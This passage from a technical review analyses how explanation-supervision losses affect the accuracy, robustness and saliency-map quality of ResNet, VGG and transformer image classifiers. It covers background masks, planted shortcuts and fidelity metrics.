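| ImageNet-A | 16.0 → 24.1 | +5.8 | +6.1 |
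| ImageNet-R | 33.8 → 36.3 | +2.7 | +2.8 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 35.4 → 36.2 | +0.9 | +1.1 |
| ObjectNet | 35.1 → 42.2 | +5.0 | +5.0 |
| SI-Score, location | 33.3 → 38.6 | +3.6 | +3.8 |
| SI-Score, rotation | 39.1 → 46.2 | +5.2 | +5.4 |
| SI-Score, size | 55.6 → 61.0 | +4.3 | +4.5 |

The gains were smallest on sketches and art, which often have a plain background or none. One would expect this if the networks improved by relying less on backgrounds. The automatic masks worked as well as the human ones. They came from TokenCut, a program that finds objects using a network trained without labels.

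The maps also improved on a separate set of images with outlined objects. Mean IoU rose in all seven networks, including from 58.3% to 65.8% for ViT-B and from 43.6% to 61.0% for the large AugReg network. Chefer and colleagues perturbed the images to test the new maps' fidelity and found that the maps still reflected what the networks relied on. Such tests don't show whether a network's strategy is good. In *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), Fel's thesis, fidelity scores barely changed when up to 30% of the training labels were wrong. The networks' accuracy on the shifted images is better evidence that they improved.

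### Where the lost accuracy went

Chefer and colleagues attribute the drop in ImageNet accuracy to the networks becoming less overfitted to ImageNet. Their other results suggest that the drop also had other causes and that much of it was avoidable.

The researchers partly chose how much accuracy to give up. Their rule of thumb was to use the highest learning rate that lowered validation accuracy by no more than 2–3% and did not raise the confidence loss. A stricter limit would probably have led to a smaller drop in accuracy on ImageNet and smaller gains elsewhere.

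They also reported results separately for classes with and without masks, averaged over the three base-size networks. On ImageNet, accuracy did not change for the 500 classes in the fine-tuning set and fell by 1.9 points for the others. Fine-tuning on half of the classes may have biased the networks towards those classes at the expense of the rest, since losing useful background cues alone should have lowered accuracy in both groups. On ImageNet-A, the two groups gained almost equally, 6.4 and 6.7 points, so the increased reliance on the object did extend to classes without masks.

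Removing or replacing terms shows where the trade-off arises in ViT-B:

| Fine-tuning of ViT-B | ImageNet (%) | ImageNet-A (%) | ObjectNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5 | 16.0 | 35.1 |
| All three terms | 80.3 | 24.1 | 42.2 |
| Without the background term | 81.5 | 19.1 | 39.7 |
| Without the foreground term | 80.2 | 24.1 | 41.8 |
| Without the confidence term | 77.8 | 17.9 | 37.6 |
| True labels in place of the confidence term | 81.7 | 21.5 | 40.3 |
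| "Right reasons" penalty and true labels | 81.9 | 18.9 | 38.1 |

The background term accounts for both the loss on ImageNet and much of the gain on the shifted sets. With true labels, though, ViT-B lost no accuracy on ImageNet and kept 5.5 of the 8.1 points gained on ImageNet-A. On DeiT-B, true labels gave the same 17.2% on ImageNet-A as the confidence term and left ImageNet accuracy only 0.1 points below the original. Training with true labels can therefore give most of the benefit with almost no loss of accuracy on ordinary images.

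The last row shows results from fine-tuning with the penalty of Ross and colleagues. The penalty improved all three scores, but Chefer and colleagues had to tune it separately for each network and could not run it successfully on some. It lowered DeiT-S's accuracy on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch.

These comparisons lack a control fine-tuned on the same 1,500 images without masks. This matters most for the confidence term. The two mask terms alone raised ViT-B's accuracy on ImageNet-A by 1.9 points, and adding the confidence term increased the gain to 8.1 points. It is unclear how much the confidence term would have raised accuracy on its own.

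### Follow-ups to the mask experiment

*Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* (2026) is the most direct follow-up. It also fine-tunes transformers by changing their relevance maps, but steers the maps towards the object's relevant features. It reports that the earlier methods it was compared with largely kept their accuracy on ImageNet and ImageNet-v2 but showed "clear degradation" on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet. In the 2022 results, by contrast, even the older penalties usually improved accuracy on those two sets. It is unclear whether "degradation" means lower accuracy than the original network or only lower accuracy than the new method, so the report doesn't overturn the 2022 gains.

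*Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (2025) replaces the penalty with a two-stage design. The first stage finds the foreground, and the second classifies the image from those regions alone. A relevance loss can only discourage the use of the background, but here the second stage never receives it. Accuracy improved significantly on test sets with misleading backgrounds.

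The same work found that simply fine-tuning DINOv2, a transformer pretrained without labels, was a strong alternative to any kind of mask. It beat all the earlier robustness methods in the comparison on Waterbirds and MetaShift, two tests with misleading backgrounds. Fine-tuning the same ViT-B design pretrained on ImageNet did not. The gains that Chefer and colleagues measured in 2022 may therefore be smaller for networks that start from better pretraining.

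## ResNet, VGG and other backbones compared

On ImageNet, the harmonizer appeared to lower VGG-16's accuracy by about two points and raise ResNet-50's by about one. Experiments so far don't show that either design reliably loses more accuracy than the other, though the two networks turn feature maps into class scores differently, which gives some reason to expect a difference. Transformers have sometimes lost less accuracy than ResNets when trained with the same explanation loss, but those comparisons also changed the network's size or the kind of saliency map.

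### Why ResNet and VGG might respond differently

A ResNet averages each of its last feature maps over all Z positions, and one linear layer turns the averages into class scores. If wₖ is a class's weight for feature map Aₖ and b is its bias, the class score is

y = b + Σₖ wₖ · (1/Z) · Σᵢⱼ Aₖ(i, j)

Grad-CAM's weight for Aₖ is then wₖ/Z, and before Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero, its map is

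M(i, j) = (1/Z) · Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(i, j)

and adding up all the positions gives

Σᵢⱼ M(i, j) = y − b

The map M divides the class score, minus its bias b, exactly among the positions. Suppose M has the values 3 and 2 on the object and 1.5 and −0.5 in the background. The score is then 6 + b. If training pushes the 1.5 to zero and changes nothing else, the score drops to 4.5 + b, and a rival class with the same bias and a total of 5 now wins.

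The network can avoid that drop in score by raising the 3 to 4.5, and an explanation loss based on the share of saliency inside the mask favors this change. The network can also carry background information into the object's cells, because the identity applies to positions in the last feature maps rather than to pixels, and each cell in the last layer of a ResNet-50 draws on a large part of the image.

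VGG-16 doesn't average its last feature maps. It flattens them into one list of numbers and passes the list through three fully connected layers, which have separate weights for each position. The gradient therefore varies across a feature map, and Grad-CAM's averaging can cancel it. For example, if a feature map has two positions with values 4 and 0 and gradients 1 and −1, the average gradient is zero. Grad-CAM then gives the map zero weight, even though value times gradient gives it a contribution of 4.

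The same difference appears elsewhere in saliency research. CAM, the predecessor of Grad-CAM, applies the linear layer's weights directly to the feature maps. *A Novel Explainable Artificial Intelligence Model in Image Classification problem* (2023) uses CAM for ResNet-50 but must use Grad-CAM for VGG-16. CAM can work on a VGG if the architecture is changed first, but Selvaraju and colleagues point out that this requires retraining and lowers accuracy. *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability* (2021) reports results for a variant called XGrad-CAM only on VGG-16, because on ResNets it gives the same map as Grad-CAM.

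This suggests the hypothesis that, when the background contains useful evidence, a penalty on final-layer Grad-CAM will reduce a ResNet's accuracy more than a VGG's, because in a ResNet the penalised values are part of the score. A VGG could satisfy the penalty by rearranging its gradients until they cancel, so its accuracy and its reliance on the background might both change less. But the VGG could also lose more accuracy than the ResNet, since the penalty could disturb its fully connected layers without removing any bad evidence.

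### Layers, biases and pooling

The contrast applies only to Grad-CAM at the last layer. Grabska-Barwińska (2020), in *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations*, multiplied each activation by its own gradient, without averaging the gradients. At any layer of a network built from ordinary units, including VGG and ResNet, these products and the contributions of all later biases add up to the class score.

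The biases can be large, however. For a photograph of a gazelle, an ordinary ResNet-50 gave a class score of 18.3, but at many layers the products had a negative sum and the biases made up the difference. Grabska-Barwińska then retrained the network while shrinking its biases to zero, and it kept more than 99% of its performance. In the retrained network, the sum at every layer equaled the new class score, 20.2. VGG-16 depends much less on its biases, and setting them to zero without retraining lowered its accuracy by less than 1%.

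Grabska-Barwińska also tested which layers give the best maps. The test alters pixels, starting with those the map ranks as least important, until the network changes its answer. A better map lets the test alter more of the image before the answer changes. As a control, the test repeats this with maps made for other images. In VGG-16, the best map averaged all layers except the input. In ResNet-50, it averaged the top two layers, and adding more layers made it slightly worse.

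Grabska-Barwińska suggests that the difference comes from how the networks shrink their feature maps. VGG-16 uses max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small block, while ResNet-50 mostly uses convolutions that skip positions. The paper recommends max-pooling for interpretability. But the networks also differ in other ways, such as ResNet's skip connections and batch normalisation (which rescales activations during training), so the role of pooling is still a guess.

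If the result about layers is right, an explanation loss at a middle layer would use a fairly good map in VGG and a poorer one in ResNet. That would fit what Rao and colleagues found on Waterbirds-100, where the ordinary ResNet-50 gained accuracy when the loss was applied at its last layer and sometimes lost accuracy when it was applied at the input. *CASE* (2025), which compares how well saliency maps distinguish between classes, also found that map quality depends heavily on the choice of layer.

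### Accuracy and map quality without an explanation loss

If accurate backbones already had good explanation maps, an explanation loss would have less to correct in them. In *Studying and Exploiting the Relationship Between Model Accuracy and Explanation Quality*, Jia, Frank and colleagues (2021) tested whether accuracy and explanation quality are linked in seven networks: AlexNet, DenseNet, Inception-V3, ResNet-18, ResNet-50, SqueezeNet and VGG-11. They trained each network on labels alone for 50 passes over the data. The two tasks were identifying 200 bird species from about 12,000 photographs with boxes around the birds, and deciding whether an image contains kahikatea, a New Zealand conifer, using 534 images on which experts had marked the trees.

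Their explanation score is an AUC, the probability that a random pixel inside the mask has a higher saliency than a random pixel outside it. They calculated it for four saliency methods. These are the results for ResNet-50 and VGG-11:

| Task and network | Accuracy (%) | Guided Grad-CAM | Input gradient | GradientSHAP | Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, ResNet-50 | 75.8 | 0.681 | 0.687 | 0.637 | 0.687 |
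| Birds, VGG-11 | 71.7 | 0.526 | 0.522 | 0.650 | 0.591 |
| Trees, ResNet-50 | 97.2 | 0.545 | 0.566 | 0.570 | 0.617 |
| Trees, VGG-11 | 96.3 | 0.587 | 0.580 | 0.600 | 0.631 |

ResNet-50 has better maps than VGG-11 on birds by three of the four methods, often by a wide margin. On trees, VGG-11 has better maps by all four, so the ranking of the two backbones depends on the task.

Jia and colleagues conclude that accuracy and explanation quality are strongly correlated. Across the seven networks, the correlation was between 0.52 and 0.75 on birds and between 0.67 and 0.79 on trees, depending on the saliency method. But with seven networks, a correlation has to exceed about 0.75 to be statistically significant, and only one of the eight correlations does. The bird correlations also depend on AlexNet, by far the least accurate network at 49.5%. Without AlexNet, they range from about −0.5 to 0.2.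 On trees, the most and least accurate networks differ by only six of the 108 test images.

They also found that accuracy and map quality were positively correlated within each network as training went on. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because both start low and improve with training, so they would correlate even if neither affected the other.

Their most practical result is about choosing when to stop training. They trained the networks on a fifth of the tree images and picked the version of each with the best weighted sum of validation accuracy and explanation score. For six of the seven networks, some weighting gave higher test accuracy than choosing by validation accuracy alone, but the gains were small. Averaged over ten random splits, ResNet-50 went from 83.43% to 83.68% and VGG-11 from 84.42% to 84.78%. These figures use whichever weighting gave the best test accuracy, so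 they overstate what a user would gain.

*Grad-CAM++* (2017) reports a similar pattern for fidelity, measured as the average drop in the network's confidence when it is given only the highlighted part of an image. The drop was 28–31% for ResNet-50, 36–47% for VGG-16 and 62–83% for AlexNet, so the more accurate networks had smaller drops. With only three networks, it is hard to tell whether accuracy or a difference in design is responsible.

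More recent evidence points the other way. Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, compared models of different sizes within the ResNet, DenseNet and ViT families, but did not test VGG. They trained each of 11 models three times on photographs of pets and on two sets of chest X-rays, then made 90 comparisons across sizes. The largest model had the best explanation maps in 11 comparisons. In 31, the sizes differed significantly but a smaller model matched or beat the largest, and in the other 48 there was no significant difference. Most of the significant differences were small.

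The clearest case of an accurate model with poor explanation maps came from X-rays of pneumothorax, or air trapped around the lung. A ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet detected the condition with an AUC of 0.87. Cedro and Chlebus then compared its Grad-CAM maps with masks marking the pneumothorax. They kept as many of the highest-valued pixels as the mask contained, and only 1.7% of them fell inside it. The masks cover 1.4% of the image on average, so a random map would do almost as well. This is partly because the maps have low resolution. On a 224-pixel image, one cell of the network's last layer covers about 2% of the area, more than the average mask.

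Grad-CAM also seems to work poorly on the transformers in this study. On pets, where a random map would score about 0.30, ViT-B/16 scored 0.31 and the pretrained ResNet-50 scored 0.46, although both classified almost perfectly. The transformer's low score may come from applying Grad-CAM to a design it wasn't made for, so it doesn't show that the transformer ignored the animals.

Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Human and Model Attention*, tried to avoid that problem by giving each design its own saliency method. They compared a ResNet-50, a ViT and Vision Mamba, which processes image patches as a sequence but replaces attention with a running summary. They checked each network's saliency maps against eye-tracking data showing where people looked, which they had not used in training. The table gives their results on chest X-rays. The overlap score treats the saliency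 and gaze maps as probability distributions and runs from 0 to 1, and the correlation compares the maps pixel by pixel.

| Network and saliency method | Accuracy (%) | Overlap with gaze | Correlation with gaze |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Grad-CAM | 78.5 | 0.545 | 0.15 |
| ResNet-50, Score-CAM | 78.5 | 0.737 | 0.35 |
| ViT, relevance map | 81.3 | 0.482 | 0.16 |
| ViT with frozen backbone, relevance map | 73.8 | 0.653 | −0.04 |
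| Vision Mamba, relevance map | 63.6 | 0.821 | −0.01 |

In the two ViT rows, freezing the pretrained backbone, so that training changed little more than the final classification layer, raised the overlap by 0.17 and lowered accuracy by 7.5 points. This may not be a real trade-off, because the correlation with gaze fell from 0.16 to slightly below zero. A map spread evenly over the X-ray could produce the same pattern, since it would overlap with wherever people looked without matching any of the detail. There was no trade-off on birds and faces, where freezing lowered both accuracy and overlap.

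With ResNet-50, replacing Grad-CAM with Score-CAM, which weights feature maps by testing their effect on the output, raised the overlap by 0.19 without changing the network. Freezing the ViT made a smaller difference. Stefani and colleagues therefore can't separate the effect of the backbone from that of the saliency method.

### Further training on VGG-16

Nguyen, Oberföll and Färber (2020) showed in *Right for the Right Reasons: Making Image Classification Intuitively Explainable* that the same backbone's saliency maps can improve with or without a loss of accuracy, depending on how the network is trained. Their ObAlEx score is the share of saliency that falls on the object, averaged over the images the network classifies correctly. It is essentially the EPG score with an object outline as the mask.

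They first adapted a pretrained VGG-16 to 3,000 photographs of dogs and cats by training only its output layer, then trained different parts of the network for another ten passes. Accuracy stayed the same whichever part they trained, but the maps were clearly better when training changed the last two blocks of convolutional layers than when it changed only the fully connected layers. The training used no explanation loss or mask, so ordinary fine-tuning can improve a map on its own. This is another reason to give the baseline the same extra fine-tuning, which the VOC and COCO experiments did not do.

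In their other experiment, Nguyen and colleagues replaced the backgrounds of 6,060 photographs from 101 categories with random pixels and trained VGG-16 on the result. Its maps concentrated more on the objects than those of a VGG-16 trained on the original photographs, but its accuracy was lower. They take this as a sign that the network trained on the originals had used the background.

The paper mentions similar results for ResNet-50 and MobileNet, a small convolutional network, which suggests that the change in training mattered more than the backbone. It omits the figures, so readers can't tell whether VGG-16 or ResNet-50 lost more accuracy.

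### The same losses on a ResNet and a transformer

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) compare backbones more directly in *MEGL*. They trained ResNet-18 and ViT-B/16 on two tasks with four existing explanation losses: HAICS, the two versions of RES, and CDEP, which penalises explanations that contradict prior knowledge. The object task has 4,790 images in 40 classes, and 402 of the images have masks. The action task has 11,511 images in 127 classes, and 1,185 of the images have masks. They used Grad-CAM to produce the saliency maps. Each cell gives the accuracy in per cent, followed by the mean IoU.

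| Training | Objects, ResNet-18 | Objects, ViT-B/16 | Actions, ResNet-18 | Actions, ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 72.7 / 0.339 | 78.6 / 0.332 | 79.7 / 0.396 | 88.5 / 0.335 |
| CDEP | 71.2 / 0.370 | 81.5 / 0.356 | 77.6 / 0.417 | 88.4 / 0.358 |
| HAICS | 72.0 / 0.369 | 81.8 / 0.344 | 76.5 / 0.414 | 88.5 / 0.356 |
| RES-G | 71.7 / 0.363 | 81.6 / 0.344 | 78.0 / 0.421 | 88.0 / 0.360 |
| RES-L | 73.1 / 0.369 | 82.1 / 0.340 | 78.9 / 0.405 | 87.6 / 0.364 |

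IoU rose in all 16 cases. ResNet-18 lost accuracy in seven of its eight cases, by an average of 0.7 points on objects and 2.0 on actions. The ViT gained about 3 points on objects with every loss function and lost an average of 0.4 on actions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that ResNet-18 lost more because it is a simpler network. ResNet-18 is a convolutional network with 11 million parameters and the ViT is a transformer with 85 million, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of size from that of architecture.

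The ViT's four gains on objects are less certain because they are all measured against one baseline run. If that run happened to come out 2 points too low, every loss would appear to add 2 points. On objects, the losses also raised the maps' IoU by an average of 0.029 in ResNet-18 but only 0.014 in the ViT, so the ViT may have kept its accuracy partly because its explanations changed less. That explanation doesn't fit the results on actions, where the ViT's maps improved more than ResNet-18's (0.025 against 0.018) and its accuracy still fell less.

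On ResNet-18, CDEP lowered accuracy on objects by 1.5 points but raised the F1 score, averaged equally over the classes, from 0.519 to 0.540. This could happen if the masks helped with rare classes and hurt with common ones. On actions, both accuracy and F1 fell.

MEGL, the method Zhang and colleagues propose, also trains on written explanations, and it was more accurate than the baseline with both backbones on both tasks. On objects, its mask component alone raised ResNet-18's accuracy from 72.7% to 73.7%. That component is a plain L1 loss between maps and masks, so supervising ResNet-18's maps doesn't always reduce its accuracy.

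A much larger gap appears in *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026), which fine-tuned ImageNet networks to match human attention. The transformer matched human attention better after training, without losing accuracy. When the researchers applied the equivalent procedure to a ResNet-50, accuracy fell from 80.3% to 68.7%, and the correlation with human attention also fell, from 0.39 to 0.11. The ResNet-50 lost accuracy without gaining better explanations, so the training most likely failed for some reason other than a trade-off between the two. The procedure used different kinds of explanation for the two networks, attention rollout for the transformer and Grad-CAM for the ResNet-50.

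### The same loss on ResNet-50 and VGG-16

Apart from the harmonizer, Yu, Franzen and colleagues (2024) offer the most direct comparison of ResNet and VGG in *Model Guidance via Explanations Turns Image Classifiers into Segmentation Models*. They trained a ResNet-50 and a VGG-16 with batch normalisation on PASCAL VOC 2012, and classification F1 stayed close to the baseline on both. The explanation maps improved enough to serve as segmentations, which assign a class to every pixel. When few images had pixel-level labels, the maps beat comparable networks designed for segmentation by up to 10 points of mean IoU.

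Their saliency map multiplies each pixel by its gradient and sums over the colour channels. They stack the maps for all classes, which gives each pixel a score for each class. The explanation loss is the cross-entropy at every pixel, with the segmentation label as the target, and is used alongside the usual classification loss.

Yu and colleagues explain the stable accuracy with an argument close to the Grad-CAM identity. If a class's map adds up to its score, then lowering the map of an absent class also lowers that class's score, which reduces the classification loss. The two losses can conflict only for classes that are present. For those, the explanation loss raises the map on the object and lowers it elsewhere, so the score could rise or fall. Most classes are absent from most photographs, so the two losses would usually push scores in the same direction.

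The argument assumes that biases don't matter, but Grabska-Barwińska's measurements make that doubtful. In the ordinary ResNet-50, the values at many layers summed to totals far from the class score. Training with the new loss might reduce the role of biases, but the argument alone doesn't establish that. The type of supervision is another plausible explanation. A segmentation label gives the right class at every pixel, including those of other objects, which is much more information than a box around one object.

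Rao and colleagues used the same kind of pixel map on an ordinary ResNet-50 and usually found that better localisation came with a lower F1. Yu and colleagues point out that these experiments applied the loss to only one randomly chosen class per image, and used losses designed for saliency maps instead of a segmentation loss. Changing the loss was enough to change the result, even with the same backbone and similar photographs.

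This comparison doesn't test the hypothesis about Grad-CAM. Multiplying each input by its own gradient avoids the averaging step that fails in VGG, so the constraint is nearly the same for both backbones and similar results should be expected. To test the hypothesis, researchers would have to penalise final-layer Grad-CAM in both networks, then use images with altered backgrounds to check whether VGG still relied on the backgrounds.

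### What a fair comparison must hold fixed

Grad-CAM is commonly applied at the last layer of every backbone, as *Playing to distraction* (2020) did when it used one Grad-CAM training scheme for Inception-V3 and DenseNet. But using the last layer doesn't impose the same constraint on ResNet and VGG, because Grad-CAM divides up the class score in ResNet but not in VGG. Multiplying activations by their own gradients would make the two more comparable.

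The maps also need the same resolution. On a 224-pixel image, the last convolutional layer has 7 by 7 cells in ResNet-50 and 14 by 14 in VGG-16. A small object might fill one cell in ResNet's grid and four in VGG's, so VGG has to match the same mask more precisely. Averaging VGG's map down to 7 by 7 before computing the loss would remove this difference.

*Learning from the Right Regions* shows how hard it is to control all of this across designs. EfficientNet-B1 and both ViTs received X-rays of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, while Swin-B received 896 by 896. The closest match is between ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32, which share a basic design, input size, layer and range of λ but differ in patch size. ViT-B/16 divides the image into a 64 by 64 grid, and ViT-B/32 into a 32 by 32 grid. At λ = 1, F1 rose for ViT-B/16 and fell slightly for ViT-B/32. If that difference is real, which single runs can't establish,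 map resolution or patch size can matter as much as the choice between a convolutional network and a transformer.

Repeated runs matter because some backbones' results vary a lot from run to run. When Cedro and Chlebus trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on the pneumothorax X-rays, its AUC averaged 0.77 over three runs with a standard deviation of 0.07, while ResNet-18 averaged 0.86 with a standard deviation of 0.01. If the baseline were a single ResNet-50 run that happened to score low, almost any explanation loss could look helpful. Pretraining matters just as much, since starting from ImageNet weights raised ResNet-50's average to 0.87 and nearly eliminated the spread.

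The explanation weight λ is the one setting that should not be the same for every backbone. Saliency maps and their gradients differ in scale, so the same λ can affect training much more in one network than in another. In the harmonizer experiments, Fel and colleagues chose a λ ten times larger for EfficientNet-B0 than for ResNet-50. A fairer method is to train each backbone at many values of λ and use Pareto fronts to compare accuracy at the same improvement in the map. Rao and colleagues did this for three versions of ResNet-50, but tested DenseNet and ViT only as B-cos networks.

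Each existing study covers part of this list. Cedro and Chlebus repeated every run and varied pretraining, but used no explanation loss. Fel and colleagues used pixel-level maps throughout and tuned λ for each backbone, but the exact scores for their ordinary and harmonized VGG come from different sources. Yu and colleagues used the same map, loss and dataset for ResNet-50 and VGG-16, but tested them on only one collection of photographs. Their result is the best available evidence on those two backbones and shows little loss of accuracy in either.

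## Image sets with planted shortcuts

When explanation supervision lowers accuracy on ordinary photographs, the network may have stopped using either useful evidence or a shortcut. It is hard to tell which, because nobody knows every cue in the photographs. In November 2026, Dembinsky and colleagues avoided this problem by planting shortcuts of known kind and strength in artificial images. Using masks to alter the training images gave the largest gains in accuracy once the shortcut stopped working, while using them to constrain the saliency map mostly improved the map.

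### Clothing on unrelated photographs

Each image shows an item of clothing from Fashion-MNIST pasted onto a photograph from CIFAR-10. Fashion-MNIST contains small grey pictures in ten classes, such as shirts, bags and boots, and CIFAR-10 contains small colour pictures of animals and vehicles. A program resized and rotated each item and placed it at random. The item's outline serves as the mask, so the masks contain no annotator mistakes.

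The network has to name the item in an image that may also contain one of three shortcuts. The first is a coloured patch. The second is the type of background. For example, trousers might usually appear in front of ships. The third is a colour cast that tints the whole image, including the item.

The shortcut matches the item's class in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images, compared with 10% if it were assigned at random. If p is that share and the mismatches fall evenly on the other nine classes, seeing the shortcut for "coat" multiplies the odds of "coat" against any other class by 9p / (1 − p). This factor is 9 at 50%, 36 at 80% and 171 at 95%, so even the weakest shortcut helps the classifier whenever an item is hard to recognise.

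Each version of the data has 20,000 training images, 5,000 validation images and two test sets of 5,000 images each. The shortcut matches the label as often as in training in the in-distribution test, but only 10% of the time in the shifted test. A clean version has no shortcut.

Dembinsky and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 from scratch and fine-tuned a ViT-B/16 pretrained on ImageNet. They tried five values of λ between 0.05 and 1 for each objective, with five runs at each value and ten runs of the baseline.

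### The four objectives

The objectives come from Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VisFIS*, who designed them for networks that answer questions about pictures. Let f be the network's output probabilities and y the right class. Let x_item be a copy of the image with everything except the item replaced by the average colour, and x_rest a copy with the item covered. S is the saliency map, scaled to add up to 1, and M is the mask. Each objective adds one of these losses to the classification loss:

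Sufficiency = cross-entropy(f(x_item), y)

Uncertainty = KL(uniform, f(x_rest))

Invariance = Σ (1 − M) · S

Alignment = 1 − cos(S, M)

The sufficiency loss trains the network to recognise the item when it appears alone. The uncertainty loss trains it to give every class a probability of 10% when the item is covered, and uses KL divergence to measure how far its output is from those probabilities. The cover is a circle because a boot-shaped cover, for example, would reveal that the item is a boot. Neither loss uses a saliency map.

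Invariance and Alignment both use the absolute input gradient for the correct class as their saliency map. Invariance penalises the share of saliency that falls outside the item. Alignment rewards a map that resembles the whole mask, so it favours saliency spread evenly over the item.

Invariance penalises the share of the gradients that falls outside the item, so a network can lower the loss without becoming less sensitive to the shortcut. Suppose the gradients add up to 4 on the item and 6 elsewhere, so the loss is 0.6. If training raises the gradients on the item to 9 and leaves the rest alone, the loss falls to 6/15 = 0.4. The "right reasons" penalty of Ross and colleagues can't be lowered this way, because it measures the absolute size of the gradients outside the mask. Alignment, like Invariance, ignores the overall strength of the map, which may be one reason why both objectives changed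 the maps more than the networks' behaviour.

Dembinsky and colleagues also trained networks on all four losses at once, using the λ they had chosen for each loss on its own. They acknowledge that a joint search might have found a better combination.

### Accuracy on the two tests

The objectives that change the images raised accuracy on the shifted test by up to 4.8 percentage points on average, compared with at most 1.6 for the objectives that constrain the map. Sufficiency gave the clearest gains, especially with patches and many of the background shortcuts. It helped less with colour casts, because the tint remains on the item after the background is removed.

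A mask that constrains a saliency map has the same limitation. It marks where the evidence should be, and the tint is within that area, so a network that classifies shirts by their tint could have a saliency map entirely inside the shirt.

The ranking of the objectives may also depend on the task. In Ying and colleagues' tests, Alignment alone gained slightly more on shifted data than Sufficiency alone.

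A lower in-distribution score can be the intended result, as in the earlier example of a 95% background cue and a 90% object cue. A network that used only the strongest planted shortcut would score 95% on the in-distribution test but 10% on the shifted one.

This interpretation of a lower score is safer here than for natural photographs, where the same drop could mean that the network had stopped using real evidence. The pasted backgrounds contain no information about the clothing except what the researchers planted, so a network loses nothing useful by ignoring them.

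Viviano and colleagues (2019) trained networks only on X-rays with the pixels outside the mask shuffled, then tested them on whole X-rays. When they had planted no link between the disease and the hospital or viewing angle, AUC fell from 0.93 to 0.90 for enlarged hearts and from 0.76 to 0.50, or chance level, for pneumonia. Training for sufficiency is less drastic because the network also trains on the complete images. Even so, a lower in-distribution score is an intended effect only if the training images contained a shortcut.

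### Reliance on the item or the shortcut

Dembinsky and colleagues tested which cue a trained network could use by showing it images that contained only the item or only the shortcut. In the shortcut-only images, the shortcut always matched the label, so a network that used it could score up to 100%.

When the training images had no shortcut, the ResNet-18 baseline relied on the item, as expected. With patches as the shortcut, it did better on the patch than on the item at all three strengths. With backgrounds and colour casts, it did better on the item when the shortcut was weak, about equally well on both at the middle strength, and increasingly better on the shortcut when it was strong.

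Sufficiency was the most reliable loss for shifting the network's reliance from the shortcut towards the item, again mainly for patches and strong background shortcuts. Uncertainty sometimes lowered accuracy on the shortcut alone, but often lowered accuracy on the item as well. Invariance and Alignment had smaller, less consistent effects. Combining all four losses sometimes changed the network's reliance a lot, often by making it much worse at reading the shortcut, but these large changes didn't always come with the best accuracy on the shifted test.

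These reliance scores have two weaknesses. First, accuracy on images that contain only the shortcut doesn't show how much weight the network gives the shortcut when an item is also visible. Even at 50%, an image with only the "coat" patch is more likely to be a coat than any other class. An ideal classifier would therefore predict "coat" and could score 100% on the patch-only images, yet still predict "boot" when a boot is clearly visible beside the patch.

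The other weakness is that the test resembles some of the training. Sufficiency trains the network on items against the average colour, which is how the researchers made the item-only images. Uncertainty trains the network to be unsure about images with the item covered, which look much like the shortcut-only images. A network could learn to be unsure when the item is missing but still rely on the patch when the item is present. The shifted test is better evidence because every image in it is complete. Sufficiency improved the score on that test too, so its effect can't come only from familiarity with cut-out items.

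### Maps that agree with the mask

Invariance and Alignment raised plausibility by up to 14 points on average. Sufficiency produced modest gains, and Uncertainty produced no consistent gains. The main score was the share of absolute saliency inside the item, which is close to the EPG score.

The 14 points partly measure what the training optimised, since the Invariance loss is one minus this share. To see whether other explanations also improved, Dembinsky and colleagues computed six kinds of saliency map for every network. The gains carried over well to two other gradient methods, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the input gradient over noisy copies of the image. They were weaker and less consistent for occlusion, LIME and SHAP, which cover parts of the image and record how the output changes. If the networks had stopped using the shortcut, all six should have improved.

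The type of shortcut made little difference to these gains. An IoU score averaged over many thresholds improved less than the share of saliency inside the clothing. Training moved saliency onto the clothing more reliably than it made the saliency map match the clothing's shape.

In *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024) found a sharper split in text classifiers. They trained networks to judge film reviews and to give explanations that matched the words people had marked as relevant, and averaged the results over 15 runs. When the explanation loss used attention in the top layer, the plausibility of that layer's attention map rose from 35.6 to 78.6 on a scale of 0 to 100. Plausibility rose only from 59.0 to 64.5 when measured with a method that traces information through all the layers, and went from 58.5 to 58.4 with another method.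 Training improved the top layer's map, but the layers below could still use other words.

They then forced the explanation loss to be low for attention rollout, which covers every layer. All the maps became much more plausible, including the two that earlier training had barely changed, which rose to 87.9 and 76.9. But F1 fell from 94.4% to 91.1% on reviews like those in training, and it also fell on reviews from other sources. These are language models, so the size of the drop may not apply to image classifiers. Still, the result suggests that when a map improves without lowering accuracy, this can be because little else in the network has changed.

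### How a better-looking map can be less faithful

Dembinsky and colleagues measured fidelity by deleting pixels in two orders, starting with either the most or the least salient. A faithful map should make the network change its answer quickly in the first case and slowly in the second. Let Tᵢ be 1 if the network still gives its original answer after i deletions from the top of the ranking, and 0 if not. Let Bᵢ be the same for deletions from the bottom. With n steps, the score is

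DDS = Σᵢ (Bᵢ − Tᵢ) · ((n − i + 1) / n)³

DDS stands for "decaying degradation score". The cubed factor gives early deletions the most weight.

An example image has four equal parts: an item, a patch and two plain areas. The network relies entirely on the patch, and its answer changes as soon as the patch is gone. With four steps, the weights are 1, 0.42, 0.125 and 0.016.

| Saliency ranking | Answer kept, deleting from the top | Answer kept, deleting from the bottom | DDS |
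|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, item, plain areas | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1.55 |
| Item, patch, plain areas | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.42 |

If training changes the map from the first to the second and leaves the network's behaviour alone, plausibility rises and fidelity falls.

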